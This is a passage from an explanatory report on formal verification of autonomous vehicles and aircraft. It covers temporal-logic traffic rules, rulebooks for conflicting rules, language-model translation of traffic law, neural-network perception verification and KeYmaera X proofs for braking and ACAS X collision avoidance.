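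A formula can also differ from the legal concept it is meant to express. Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017), in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, reduced this risk with a theorem prover. They wrote the rules in abstract terms such as "safe distance", defined each term through positions, speeds and accelerations, and verified these definitions. The theorem prover could then generate a program that checks whether a car obeys the rules. The proof connects the program to the abstract rule, but people still have to judge whether that rule matches the law.

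Motorways are also an easy case because they have no crossing traffic. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff) later extended the approach to junctions with traffic lights, with signs and with neither.

### By how much is a rule met?

A true-or-false formula treats a car that is one centimetre too close the same as one that is ten metres too close. Signal temporal logic, which applies temporal logic to measured quantities, also gives each formula a robustness value. The value is positive if the car meets the rule and negative if it violates it, and its size shows by how much. Engineers calculate it step by step:

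- For "x ≥ c", it is x − c.
- For "not φ", it is the value of φ with the sign reversed.
- For "φ and ψ", it is the smaller of the two values, and for "φ or ψ", the larger.
- For G φ, it is the smallest value of φ from that moment on, and for F φ, the largest.

Suppose a car must stay at least 24 metres behind another, and measurements show gaps of 30, 26, 21 and 25 metres. The margins are 6, 2, −3 and 1 metres, so the robustness of G (gap ≥ 24) is the smallest of these, −3. If the third gap had been 27 metres, the robustness would have been 1, and the car would still have met the rule if every gap had been up to a metre shorter.

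If a rule covers both distance and speed, calculating this number means comparing metres with metres per second. Someone has to choose a common scale, and that choice affects the result. The number also depends only on the worst moment, so a car that is 3 metres too close for one second gets a worse value than one that is 2 metres too close for a minute.

*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark with 19 driving rules. It scores the distance to other vehicles by the worst moment by default but also offers the sum of all violations, and the two scores can favour different drives. Its rule against leaving the drivable area first measured how much of the car was outside it. That measure stops growing once the whole car is outside, however far the car goes, so Chang and colleagues added the square of the car's distance from the drivable area.

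### When rules conflict

Rulebooks, which the self-driving company nuTonomy developed for its cars, are designed to show which rule a car should break when it can't obey them all. Robustness values don't show this. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) defines a rule as a function that gives every possible course of events a violation score of zero or more. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority, which may leave some pairs unranked. A course of events x is at least as good as another, y, if for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less.

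Suppose a stopped vehicle blocks part of the lane, and the lane has a solid line on its left. In a simplified version of an example by Censi and colleagues, the car has three options:

| Option | Blocked | Crosses the line | Too close to the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind it | yes | no | yes |
| Squeeze past within the lane | no | no | yes |
| Pass it across the line | no | yes | no |

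If getting past the vehicle has the highest priority, staying behind it is the worst option. The rulebook allows either way of passing unless it also ranks the other two rules, keeping to the lane and keeping clear of the vehicle. The car squeezes past within its lane if keeping to the lane ranks higher, and crosses the line if keeping clear ranks higher.

If the lane is too narrow to pass the stopped vehicle without crossing the line, the car must either wait or cross. The ranking above makes it cross. But German courts have ruled that a driver may not cross a solid line to overtake a vehicle that has stopped for oncoming traffic before turning left. A rulebook that complies with that ruling has to rank not crossing the line above getting past, which makes the car wait. The courts allow drivers to cross in exceptional cases, and a broken-down vehicle might be one. The right ranking may therefore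 depend on why the vehicle has stopped, which the car has to determine.

If the car is going too fast to stop and the other lane is empty, a higher-ranked rule against collisions makes it cross the line. For cases where there is an oncoming car, Censi and colleagues suggest ranking the rule against collisions that are the car's fault above the rule against other collisions. The car then hits the obstacle in its lane instead of the oncoming car. This captures the RSS idea of responsibility, but with a strict ranking the car would also accept a severe crash caused by somebody else to avoid a slight one that it caused itself. Censi and colleagues also describe a rule that scores the energy transferred to human bodies, and ranking it above both collision rules could prevent this.

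Real cars already make such choices. Chang and colleagues describe a Waymo that swerved out of its lane, almost into oncoming traffic, to avoid a scooter rider who had fallen in front of it, and a Tesla that drove into the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. They interpret the Tesla's behavior as ranking passenger comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. A written rulebook would let a regulator see such a ranking and object to it. Waymo's trouble with school buses also came from a wrong ranking. Writing the ranking down would not have corrected it, but reviewers could have checked it.

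To compare whole drives, Chang and colleagues give each rule a weight of 2ᵐ, where m is the number of rules ranked below it, and add up the weights of the violated rules. Breaking one rule always adds more to the total than breaking all the rules below it together. But the total depends only on whether a car broke each rule, not how badly. The weights also rank some pairs of rules that the rulebook leaves unranked, because one rule may have more rules below it than the other.

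Recent work applies rulebooks to planning. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) extends them to uncertain outcomes. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) describes a planner evaluated with 25 rules. Two of them, on turn signals and lane selection, are placeholders that no drive can violate. Others measure how closely the car follows a recorded drive, which is not a legal or safety requirement. Readers therefore need the rule definitions to interpret the number of rules satisfied.

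### Can a language model translate the law?

Experts wrote all these formulas by hand, and each country has its own traffic law. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could do the work. They had GPT-4.1 translate twenty rules about solid white lines, from German court decisions, into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. Their prompt told the model to identify who must do what, describe the traffic scene including anything not stated in the rule, write the logic, and explain the result.

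Human reviewers judged 15 of the 20 programs correct. When the researchers instead showed the model 19 worked examples and asked for a direct translation, it got 12 right. The new prompt succeeded on four rules where the direct method failed, and the reverse happened on one rule, so the difference could easily be due to chance. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and newer models may do better.

None of the methods could translate a rule that forbids drivers to start overtaking if the lane is too narrow to overtake without crossing the line. The model failed to connect the lane's width to the ban. It also tended to turn rules such as "stop until the light turns green" into permanent prohibitions, since Prolog has no built-in way to express "until". It did not consistently determine which rule takes precedence when two conflict.

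Language models can do much better on text that is already precise. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) translates instructions, not laws, into linear temporal logic, and prompts the user for help when its uncertainty is too high. With a target of 99% correct translations, it achieved 99.2% on instructions similar to those used to calibrate it, and prompted the user for help in 4% of cases.

Traffic law is harder to write as a formula partly because the text leaves out some of the information a formula needs. When a rule mentioned a safe distance, GPT-4.1 often produced a term called "safe_distance" without defining it in metres. A better model could propose a number, but a court or a regulator would still have to decide whether it was right.

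## How can the part that sees be checked?

A formula such as gap > d compares two distances, but a camera delivers only pixel values. A neural network usually has to turn these into distances, speeds and kinds of object, and the RSS proofs assume that it does so correctly. To check the network itself, an engineer needs a property it should satisfy, such as reporting a pedestrian whenever the image shows one. But nobody can define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, and Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, consider it unrealistic to define even a lane marking that way.

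Researchers often check a substitute called local robustness. They choose an image x₀ that the network classifies correctly, and require the same answer for every image that differs from it only slightly:

if |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every i, then class(x) = class(x₀)

Here xᵢ is one of the numbers that make up the image, and ε is the largest change allowed to any of them. A person only has to judge what x₀ shows, so the property needs no definition of a pedestrian. It still covers far too many images to test them all. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and if each may go up or down by one brightness level, there are about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ possible pictures.

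All those pictures look the same to a person, though. Dusk, rain and skid marks change an image much more. If ε is large enough to include a night-time version of the scene, the set also includes pictures that no camera could take, as Ghalan and colleagues point out. A network may fail on those pictures and still work at night. Local robustness also doesn't cover scenes unlike the chosen ones, so a network can be robust around every test image and still miss a pedestrian in an unusual pose.

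The property also doesn't cover how the car uses the classification. When Uber's test car changed its classification of Elaine Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions. If it had kept them, the change might have done no harm.

### How to prove something about a neural network

A neural network is made of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights set during training, adds up the results, and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Two such neurons are enough to show how verification works:

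y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose x can be any number from −1 to 1, and an engineer wants to prove that y is never more than 1. Bound propagation starts with the range of the input and uses it to calculate the range of each neuron. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum, y, lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it allows both neurons to equal 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

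The program can get a tighter answer by splitting the problem at x = 0:

| Input | ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |

In both cases y is at most 1, which proves the property.

Modern programs also keep track of how each neuron depends on the input. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never above the straight line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is never above (1 − x)/2. The two lines add up to 1, which proves the property without splitting. But in a network with many layers, the gaps between the lines and the true values build up, and the program has to split again.

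Each neuron that can switch between zero and a positive value may double the number of cases, so 300 such neurons could produce 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A fast method for every such network would therefore also provide fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. One of these is deciding whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a given logical formula. A ReLU network can encode such a formula, so answering a question about the network's output can be as hard as solving the formula.

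This result concerns the worst case, and practical tools have improved greatly. Researchers first tried Reluplex on 45 networks of 300 neurons each, which advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Some checks took days and others never finished. By 2025, three tools could answer each of the 186 questions in the standard set within about two minutes.

### What the tools can handle

That comparison comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition for programs that verify neural networks. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that the best programs now combine linear bounds, calculated on graphics processors, with case splitting. The winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 2,575 of the 2,699 questions in the main track, or 95%. But 1,080 of those questions were about sentence classifiers with only about 4,000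 adjustable parameters. Its results on aircraft advice and on images varied more:

| Task | Parameters | Questions | Proofs | Counterexamples | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision advice for aircraft | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Small photos, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 200 | 137 | 38 | 87.5% |
| Small photos, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 100 | 29 | 64.5% |
| Small photos, transformer networks | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 125 | 0 | 62.5% |
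| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 45 | 0 | 43 | 95.6% |
| Larger photos | 138 million | 18 | 17 | 1 | 100% |

A network with more parameters isn't necessarily harder to verify. The largest network in the table has 138 million parameters, but some of the questions about it allow only a single pixel to change, which makes them easier. The transformers are far smaller but were the hardest for the tool, because they use more complicated operations than ReLU. The team behind α,β-CROWN had also proposed all three sets of small photos and removed questions that a basic method could answer, so the remaining questions were harder than a random selection would have been.

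A verifier can settle most cases even when the networks aren't robust, because a counterexample also settles a case. For traffic signs, α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 43 of 45 cases and proved robustness in none. Each counterexample was an image, altered by no more than 15 brightness levels out of 255, that changed the network's answer.

The proofs also depend on the verification program being correct. In one set of 50 questions, every property has a hidden counterexample, yet two of the competing tools wrongly reported a total of 30 proofs. Another tool reported 190 proofs for the photos with 100 classes, and 19 of these turned out to be wrong when the organisers allowed for rounding differences of up to a millionth. Some counterexamples worked on one type of computer but not on another. Kaulen and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

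### Specifying the whole system

Even a perfect tool would need a property worth proving, and objects are hard to define in pixels. Seshia and colleagues advise specifying the complete system, which avoids this problem. For example, "the car stays in its lane" can be specified in terms of positions, without defining a car or a lane in pixels.

Several groups have tried this on an aircraft that taxis by camera. In Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, the aircraft moves at 5 metres per second along a runway that extends 10 metres to each side of the centre line. A neural network looks at the view from the wing and estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centre line, in metres, and its heading error θ, in degrees. A simple rule then sets the steering angle:

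φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

The property that |p| never exceeds 10 can hold despite many errors by the network. If the estimate of p is always 1 metre too high, the aircraft settles 1 metre to one side of the centre line, because that is where the rule stops steering. If the estimate of θ is always 5 degrees too high, it settles about 3 metres to the side. Neither error matters much in the middle of a wide runway, but a brief large error near the edge might. A limit on the network's average error would not distinguish between these cases.

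To prove the property, engineers need a model of the closed loop, including the camera. A few equations describe the aircraft's movement, but no equation gives the image the camera will take from a particular position. The methods below differ mainly in what they use in place of the camera.

### A generated view of the runway

Katz and colleagues replaced the camera with a second neural network that generates its images. They collected 10,000 images from a flight simulator, all from one 200-metre stretch of runway, and reduced each to 8 by 16 grey pixels, the format the steering network uses. They then trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce images that another network can't tell from the originals. The generator receives p, θ and two extra numbers representing variations such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. Finally, they trained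 a simpler network to imitate the generator so that verification would be feasible.

Joining the generator to the steering network gives a single network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels. Katz and colleagues divided the positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. For each cell, they used bound propagation and splitting to find the full range of steering angles the network could produce, and worked out which cells the aircraft could reach next. Repeating this step gives every cell the aircraft could reach.

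They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position if its heading error is reasonably small. If it starts near an edge and points outwards, the result is inconclusive. They also proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway and pointing within 10 degrees of straight ahead gets close to the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there.

The proof covers every image the generator can produce, and no others, so it excludes a patch of snow or a parked vehicle unless the generator can produce one. Katz and colleagues measured how far each training image was from the closest image the generator could produce. This shows how well the generator covers its training images, but not how well those images represent real runways. The training images came from one simulated runway, and Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work.

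The images were also very simple. Each had 128 numbers, reduced from a colour picture of 200 by 360 pixels, or 216,000 numbers (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024, *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*).

Other researchers calculate the image from the geometry of a simple camera and a scene built from triangles. This method needs no training images, but someone has to build the scene. Mitra and colleagues report that the largest scenes, with up to 800 triangle edges, took about an hour to check.

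### From taxiing to emergency braking

Cai and colleagues applied the generator method to a car that must stop before hitting a stationary obstacle. They divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells, but for 38% of them could not determine whether the car would stop in time. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, determined this for every cell. They proved that the car stops in time from 6,536 cells and found a collision in the other 3,464.

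The method first simulates many runs from each cell to look for a collision. If it finds none, it calculates every state the car could reach. When that calculation becomes too imprecise, the method also works backwards from the collision to find the states that could lead to it, and checks that the car can't reach any of them. Working backwards supplied more than half of the proofs. The whole process took 1,043 hours of GPU time for greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels.

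A GAN's extra inputs have no physical meaning, so an engineer can't tell which weather or lighting a proof over a range of them covers. Akinwande and colleagues also address this weakness, with their own image generator, a "world model", that uses physical quantities such as lighting instead. With it, they have decided more than 80% of the cells for colour images, and nearly all of the rest have not yet been analysed.

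The colour version required replacing the network that estimates distance with a simpler one. The original's estimates were off by 17 centimetres on average, and the replacement's by 38. But about ten hours of computing verified 120 cells with the simpler network and only 10 with the original. A developer may therefore have to choose between a more accurate network and one that is easier to verify.

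The results hold for the generated images. Akinwande and colleagues found that their generator matched held-out simulated camera images better than the earlier GANs did. But they have no proof connecting the generator to the simulated camera, and they have not yet trained it on images from a real camera.

### Using measured error rates

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, leave out the images altogether. They studied TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft near the centre line of a taxiway. It takes full colour images and has 24 layers. Păsăreanu and colleagues ran it on 11,108 images for which they knew the true position and heading, and counted its errors. For heading, they used three ranges, numbered 0 to 2:

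| True range | Network estimates 0 | Network estimates 1 | Network estimates 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| 1 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| 2 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

This table and a similar one for position replace the camera and the network. Combined with a simple model of the aircraft and its controller, they form a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. A probabilistic model checker can then calculate the chance that the aircraft ever gets more than 8 metres from the centre line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it. The calculation doesn't get harder as the network grows, so the method can handle networks far too large for bound propagation.

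The table shows a zero because the network never mistook range 1 for range 2 in 2,101 images. By the formula used for miles without a death, the true rate of this error could still be as high as 0.14% at 95% confidence. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also calculate a confidence interval for the final probability of failure.

The Markov chain treats the errors in successive images as independent. In range 2, the network is wrong 48.4% of the time, so under this assumption the chance of ten errors in a row is only about 1 in 1,400. But if low sun is causing the errors, the network will probably get the next image wrong too, and the real chance of ten in a row could be close to 48%. Mitra and colleagues list models that follow perception over time as future work.

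Păsăreanu and colleagues state two further assumptions. The test images must be a representative sample of what the camera will see, and conditions must not change afterwards. If wet taxiways are rare in the sample but common at the airport, the probabilities in the table will be wrong, and so will the result.

### Perception contracts

Engineers can also work out which errors the rest of the system can tolerate, then check whether the network makes only those errors. Mitra and colleagues call this limit on errors a perception contract, which is a relation M(s, ŝ) between the true state s and the network's estimate ŝ.

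Take the car from the earlier example, which travels at 65 miles per hour and needs 85 metres to stop for stationary traffic. Suppose it brakes as soon as the estimated distance is 94 metres or less. A suitable contract is

if the true distance ≤ 85 metres, then the estimate ≤ 94 metres

If the network satisfies this contract, the car always begins to brake in time. The contract allows an error of 50 metres when the traffic is 300 metres away, because the car doesn't need an accurate estimate at that distance. A network that always reported traffic 50 metres away would also satisfy the contract, but the car would never set off. Engineers therefore need a second requirement that limits false alarms.

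The method has two steps. Engineers prove that the rest of the system is safe whenever the estimates satisfy the contract, using existing methods for systems without neural networks. They also have to show that the network satisfies the contract. The tools from VNN-COMP can't do this, because the contract refers to the true distance, and no formula connects an image to that distance. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) relies on measured data for the second step, because the perception software and the effects of its surroundings are so complex.

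The limits of testing therefore apply here too, although the question is smaller. If 3,000 independent images all satisfy the contract, an engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand images would violate it. The earlier example allowed sensing to fail once in a million encounters. Confirming that rate with the same confidence would take about three million independent encounters without a failure, and many pictures of the same lorry would count as one encounter.

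Researchers have built contracts for lane keeping in simulated cars and farm robots, for aircraft landing and for formation flight. They have also used contracts to find a safe operational design domain. For a landing system, they started with a wide range of lighting and sun angles and narrowed it until the network satisfied a contract strict enough to prove a safe landing. Each range they accept still depends on the images they used to check it.

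### Steering between the tested conditions

Ghalan and colleagues needed no contract for their steering networks, because they checked the steering angle directly. They had the simulator render the same view twice, once in clear weather and once in fog, at night or in low sun. They then defined all the blends of the two images:

x(s) = x_clear + s × (x_fog − x_clear), with s from 0 to 1

The tool handles one unknown number, s, instead of thousands of separate pixels. It divides the range of s into 16 pieces and calculates bounds on the steering angle for each.

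The permitted error comes from the width of the lane. The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.16, which leaves 0.67 metres on each side. A steering error Δ, in radians, that lasts for a time T moves a car sideways by about

v²T²Δ / 2L

where v is its speed and L the distance between its axles. At 20 miles per hour, with T set to 1.85 seconds, an error of 0.84 degrees uses up the 0.67 metres. At 65 miles per hour, the same formula would allow only 0.08 degrees. Ghalan and colleagues estimated T from the highway drives and used the same value on the arterial road.

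They certified a network if its average steering shift over the whole route stayed within this limit, even if the strength of the fog could vary from point to point. They also drove each network in the simulator at full strength:

| Road and training | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear weather only | certified, stayed in lane | not certified, left lane | not certified, left lane |
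| Highway, all four conditions | certified, stayed in lane | certified, stayed in lane | certified, stayed in lane |
| Arterial road, clear weather only | not certified, left lane | not certified, left lane | not certified, left lane |
| Arterial road, all four conditions | not certified, stayed in lane | not certified, stayed in lane | certified, stayed in lane |

The calculation agreed with the drive in 10 of the 12 cases. In the other two, it erred on the side of caution, since the car stayed in its lane without a certificate. In the worst certified case, low sun on the arterial road, the car drifted 2.19 feet, which is all the room it had. The certificate limits only the steering shift that the disturbance adds, and with this network the car already drifted up to 1.30 feet in clear weather.

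Averaging over the whole route is a weakness because it can hide a few large errors. If fog shifted the steering by ten times the limit at five neighbouring points out of 133, and not at all elsewhere, the average would be only 38% of the limit. The network would be certified, although the car would probably leave its lane. Ghalan and colleagues first tried judging each network by its worst single image, but that rejected networks that drove well. An average over each few seconds of driving would be a better test of whether the car stays in its lane.

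The proof applies to the actual weights of four networks, with 5,152 to 101,888 ReLU neurons each. It covers every blend at the sampled points on two simulated roads. It doesn't cover rain, which the simulator draws with random variation, or views from elsewhere in the lane.

A network's reaction to fog can depend heavily on how the fog is created. In an experiment they later abandoned, Ghalan and colleagues tried to create fog with a standard physical formula. It looked fairly similar to the simulator's fog, but the network reacted to it much more strongly. Real fog could also look similar to simulated fog but affect the network differently. Ghalan and colleagues couldn't use an existing collection of real photographs, because its clear and foggy pictures came from separate drives, so the camera's position had changed as well as the weather.

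### Do the test images represent the road?

Every method here that covers more than small changes to a picture relies on a sample of images, except where researchers calculate the image from geometry. Mitra and colleagues warn that guarantees based on such samples hold only while the system stays within a narrow operational design domain. Developers can generate as many labelled images as they like in a simulator, because it stores the position of every object, but labelled images from real roads are expensive.

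Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, try to measure whether error rates estimated from one sample of images still hold in new surroundings. They start with a table of error rates, like the one for TaxiNet, but give each rate a range to allow for the limited number of images. A model checker calculates the lowest probability of safe behaviour for any rates within those ranges. They then collect data in the new surroundings and calculate how likely it is that the rates there fall within the same ranges. The result might be 90% confidence that the system is safe at least 99% of the time.

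TaxiNet estimated heading range 1 correctly in 95.7% of images, with a 95% confidence interval of 94.8% to 96.5%. Suppose engineers test it at another airport, with no prior view about its accuracy there, and it gets 90 of 100 such images right. The chance that its true accuracy there lies within the original interval is then about 1.5%, so they shouldn't rely on the old safety figure. If it gets 96 right, the chance is still only about a third, because 100 images are too few to determine the accuracy that precisely.

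Peper and colleagues tested their method on a simulated vehicle that follows waypoints and on a toy car that has to rock its way up a hill. The method reliably distinguished familiar surroundings from changed ones. On a real road, engineers would have to collect images with known true distances in each new place, and images from a dry week would not show how the network performs in snow. Mitra and colleagues suggest adding detectors that recognise unfamiliar images while the system is in use.

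Retraining the network also puts its error rates and bounds out of date, even if the road stays the same. Mitra and colleagues say it is an open question how to carry a proof over from one version of a network to the next.

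## What can be proved about decisions and control?

After perception supplies a distance and a speed, the car's software decides what to do. It decides in separate steps, perhaps ten times a second, while the car moves continuously between them. Engineers call this combination a hybrid system. The search that found all 188 states of the pedestrian crossing can't work here, because position and speed can take infinitely many values. Theorem proving can cover them all because it treats position and speed as symbols instead of trying particular numbers.

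André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon University developed differential dynamic logic, a notation for stating and proving properties of hybrid systems. He and his colleagues built KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for this logic. In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) explain the method using the example of a car that drives straight towards a stationary obstacle.

### A car that must stop in time

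Let d be the distance to the obstacle and v the car's speed. At the start of each control cycle, the controller either accelerates at a rate A or brakes at a rate b. It can't change its choice until the next cycle, up to ε seconds later, so it should accelerate only if the car could still stop afterwards. The room it needs is the RSS safe distance from a stationary car, with one cycle as the response time. Rearranging that formula gives the condition for accelerating:

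v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv) ≤ d

The first term is the braking distance from the current speed, and the rest is the extra distance needed to allow for one cycle of acceleration. At 10 metres per second, with braking of 5 m/s², acceleration of 2 m/s² and a cycle of 0.1 seconds, the left side is 10 + 1.4 × 1.01, or about 11.4 metres.

To prove that the condition prevents a collision, an engineer writes the controller and the car's motion as a single program. Without the disturbances that Fulton and Platzer also include, one cycle is

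((?room; a := A) ∪ a := −b); t := 0; {d′ = −v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε}

The test "?room" allows acceleration only if the condition above holds, and ∪ leaves the choice between the two options open. The curly brackets contain differential equations, which give each quantity's rate of change. The distance shrinks at the speed v, the speed changes at the rate a, and a clock t limits the length of the cycle. If "cycle" stands for this whole program, the property to prove is

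v² ≤ 2bd → [cycle*] d ≥ 0

The star means the cycle repeats any number of times, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". A run may end partway through a cycle, so the formula also covers the moments between choices.

The statement d ≥ 0 is too weak to carry the proof from one cycle to the next. A car one metre from the obstacle at 10 metres per second satisfies it and is about to crash. The proof needs an invariant, which is a statement that holds at the start and that every cycle preserves. Here the invariant is v² ≤ 2bd, which means that the car could still stop in time if it braked now. The proof then goes as follows:

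1. The invariant holds at the start, because the formula assumes it.
2. Braking preserves it. While the car brakes, v² falls at a rate of 2bv. The distance shrinks at the rate v, so 2bd also falls at a rate of 2bv, and the inequality stays true.
3. Accelerating preserves it too. The test "?room" requires enough distance for the inequality to hold after a full cycle, and a shorter cycle needs less.
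4. Since v² is never negative, the invariant implies that d is never negative either.

Suppose the car is 11.414 metres from the obstacle and accelerates. A tenth of a second later, its speed is 10.2 metres per second and the distance is 10.404 metres, so v² and 2bd are both 104.04. The car has no margin left and must brake in the next cycle. It comes to rest just touching the obstacle. Fulton and Platzer use strict inequalities, so their car stops before it touches the obstacle.

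Finding the invariant is often the hard part. No algorithm can decide every formula of this kind, so people have to guide the prover. KeYmaera, the older version of the tool, had procedures that searched for invariants, but *Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems* (2014) warned that they may fail in practice.

The proof holds for any positive A, b and ε, but an engineer still has to supply the right values for a real car. If the brakes can provide only 4 m/s² of deceleration on a wet road, the car that accelerated when it was 11.4 metres from the obstacle hits it at about 4.6 m/s. Fulton and Platzer deal with such errors by adding an unknown disturbance to the acceleration. If this disturbance can be as much as 1 m/s² in the wrong direction, the car must be at least 14.3 metres from the obstacle before it may accelerate. The disturbance can vary freely within its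 limits, but someone has to set them.

### Aircraft on a collision course

The same method has helped engineers analyse ACAS X, a much larger system developed by the US Federal Aviation Administration. ACAS X warns pilots who are about to come too close to another aircraft and tells them how fast to climb or descend. Its predecessor, TCAS, prevented several collisions but not the one over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. TCAS had instructed both crews, but one followed an air traffic controller's contrary order.

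ACAS X aims to prevent near-collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. It chooses among 16 instructions, such as "do not descend" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more", or gives none. It chooses mainly by using a precomputed table that scores each option. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) reports that the table divides the possible encounters into 29 million regions, and that a direct proof would therefore have to cover at least half a trillion cases.

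Platzer and his colleagues therefore proved something about the instructions instead of the table. For each instruction, they worked out a safe region, meaning the distances, heights and speeds from which every permitted way of obeying the instruction avoids a near-collision. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) gives the form of their theorem, in which L means that the instruction is safe:

(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)*] nocol

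In each round, the system either issues a new instruction that passes the test L or keeps the old one. The pilot then chooses an acceleration, and the aircraft move. If the encounter starts in a safe region, no near-collision occurs. L plays the same role as the condition v² ≤ 2bd in the car example.

As an example of a safe region, suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height, straight towards each other, at a combined speed of 800 feet per second. One is told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. Under ACAS X's assumptions, its pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity or more. The aircraft then takes up to 5.6 seconds to gain 100 feet, so it has to start climbing by the time the two are about 4,900 feet apart. The specification also allows the pilot five seconds to react, so the instruction has to come by the time they are about 8,900 feet apart.

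Engineers can compare these regions with the real system's advice. In 2015, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, Platzer and colleagues did this for the version of ACAS X then under development and found cases where its advice conflicted with their safety theorem. The theorem gives no assurance that the advice in these cases is safe, although the aircraft wouldn't necessarily collide. Each conflict gives the developers a specific encounter to examine.

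The early proofs assumed that the other aircraft, called the intruder, flies in a straight line at a constant speed. If the intruder in the example instead starts climbing at 1,000 feet per minute when the first aircraft starts its own climb, the first aircraft needs about 17 seconds to gain 100 feet on it, rather than 5.6.

Cleaveland and colleagues removed this assumption by treating the encounter as a game between two pilots. One tries to avoid a near-collision, and the other, the intruder, may do anything within stated limits. The first pilot has to choose an acceleration before knowing the intruder's choice. They identified conditions under which the first pilot can always prevent a near-collision, and proved this in KeYmaera X. The proofs cover intruders that change their vertical speed and, in one model, their horizontal direction.

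The limits on the intruder must be strict enough that the first aircraft can counter the intruder's worst manoeuvre. Nobody could prove the theorem without these limits, because an intruder that is more agile in every way can always force a collision. The theorem establishes only that a safe manoeuvre exists, and the pilot still has to fly it.

### Checking what a program decides

Cars and aircraft also make decisions that depend less on exact distances, such as whether to wait for a school bus or join a line of vehicles. In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Dennis describes a way to check these decisions if they are made by a small symbolic program, called a rational or cognitive agent. The agent has goals, beliefs (facts that other software has derived from the sensors), and plans (rules for what to do given its beliefs and goals). Other components handle perception and steering.

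Such an agent seldom uses exact sensor values. It may believe that there is an obstacle without calculating with the distance. The number of situations it can distinguish is therefore often small enough for model checking. Dennis and her colleagues extended Java PathFinder, a model checker for Java programs, to run an agent's program on every combination of beliefs. The extended version checks formulas in temporal logic with extra symbols for what the agent believes, wants, intends and does.

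Dennis's simplest example has two plans, "if you believe there is an obstacle, stop" and "if you believe there is a path, follow it". The property to check is that an agent that believes there is an obstacle tries to stop. The two beliefs give four possible cases. If the second plan has priority, the property fails in the case where the agent believes there is both an obstacle and a path, because it follows the path. Dennis reports that the errors her group finds are typically of this kind, where nobody has correctly specified what to do when several things happen at once.

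Waymo's school-bus fault was similar. If an agent had made the decision with the same two rules, the cases would have been:

| Believes a school bus is signalling | Believes it is in a priority vehicle's way | With the wrong priority | With the right priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | drives on | drives on |
| yes | no | stays stopped | stays stopped |
| no | yes | moves out of the way | moves out of the way |
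| yes | yes | moves off | stays stopped |

A model checker would immediately find the error in the last row if someone had written down the property "stay stopped while you believe a school bus is signalling". But it would have found no error in Austin the following January, when a remote worker told the car that the bus had no active signals, because an agent that believed this would have followed all its rules when it drove past.

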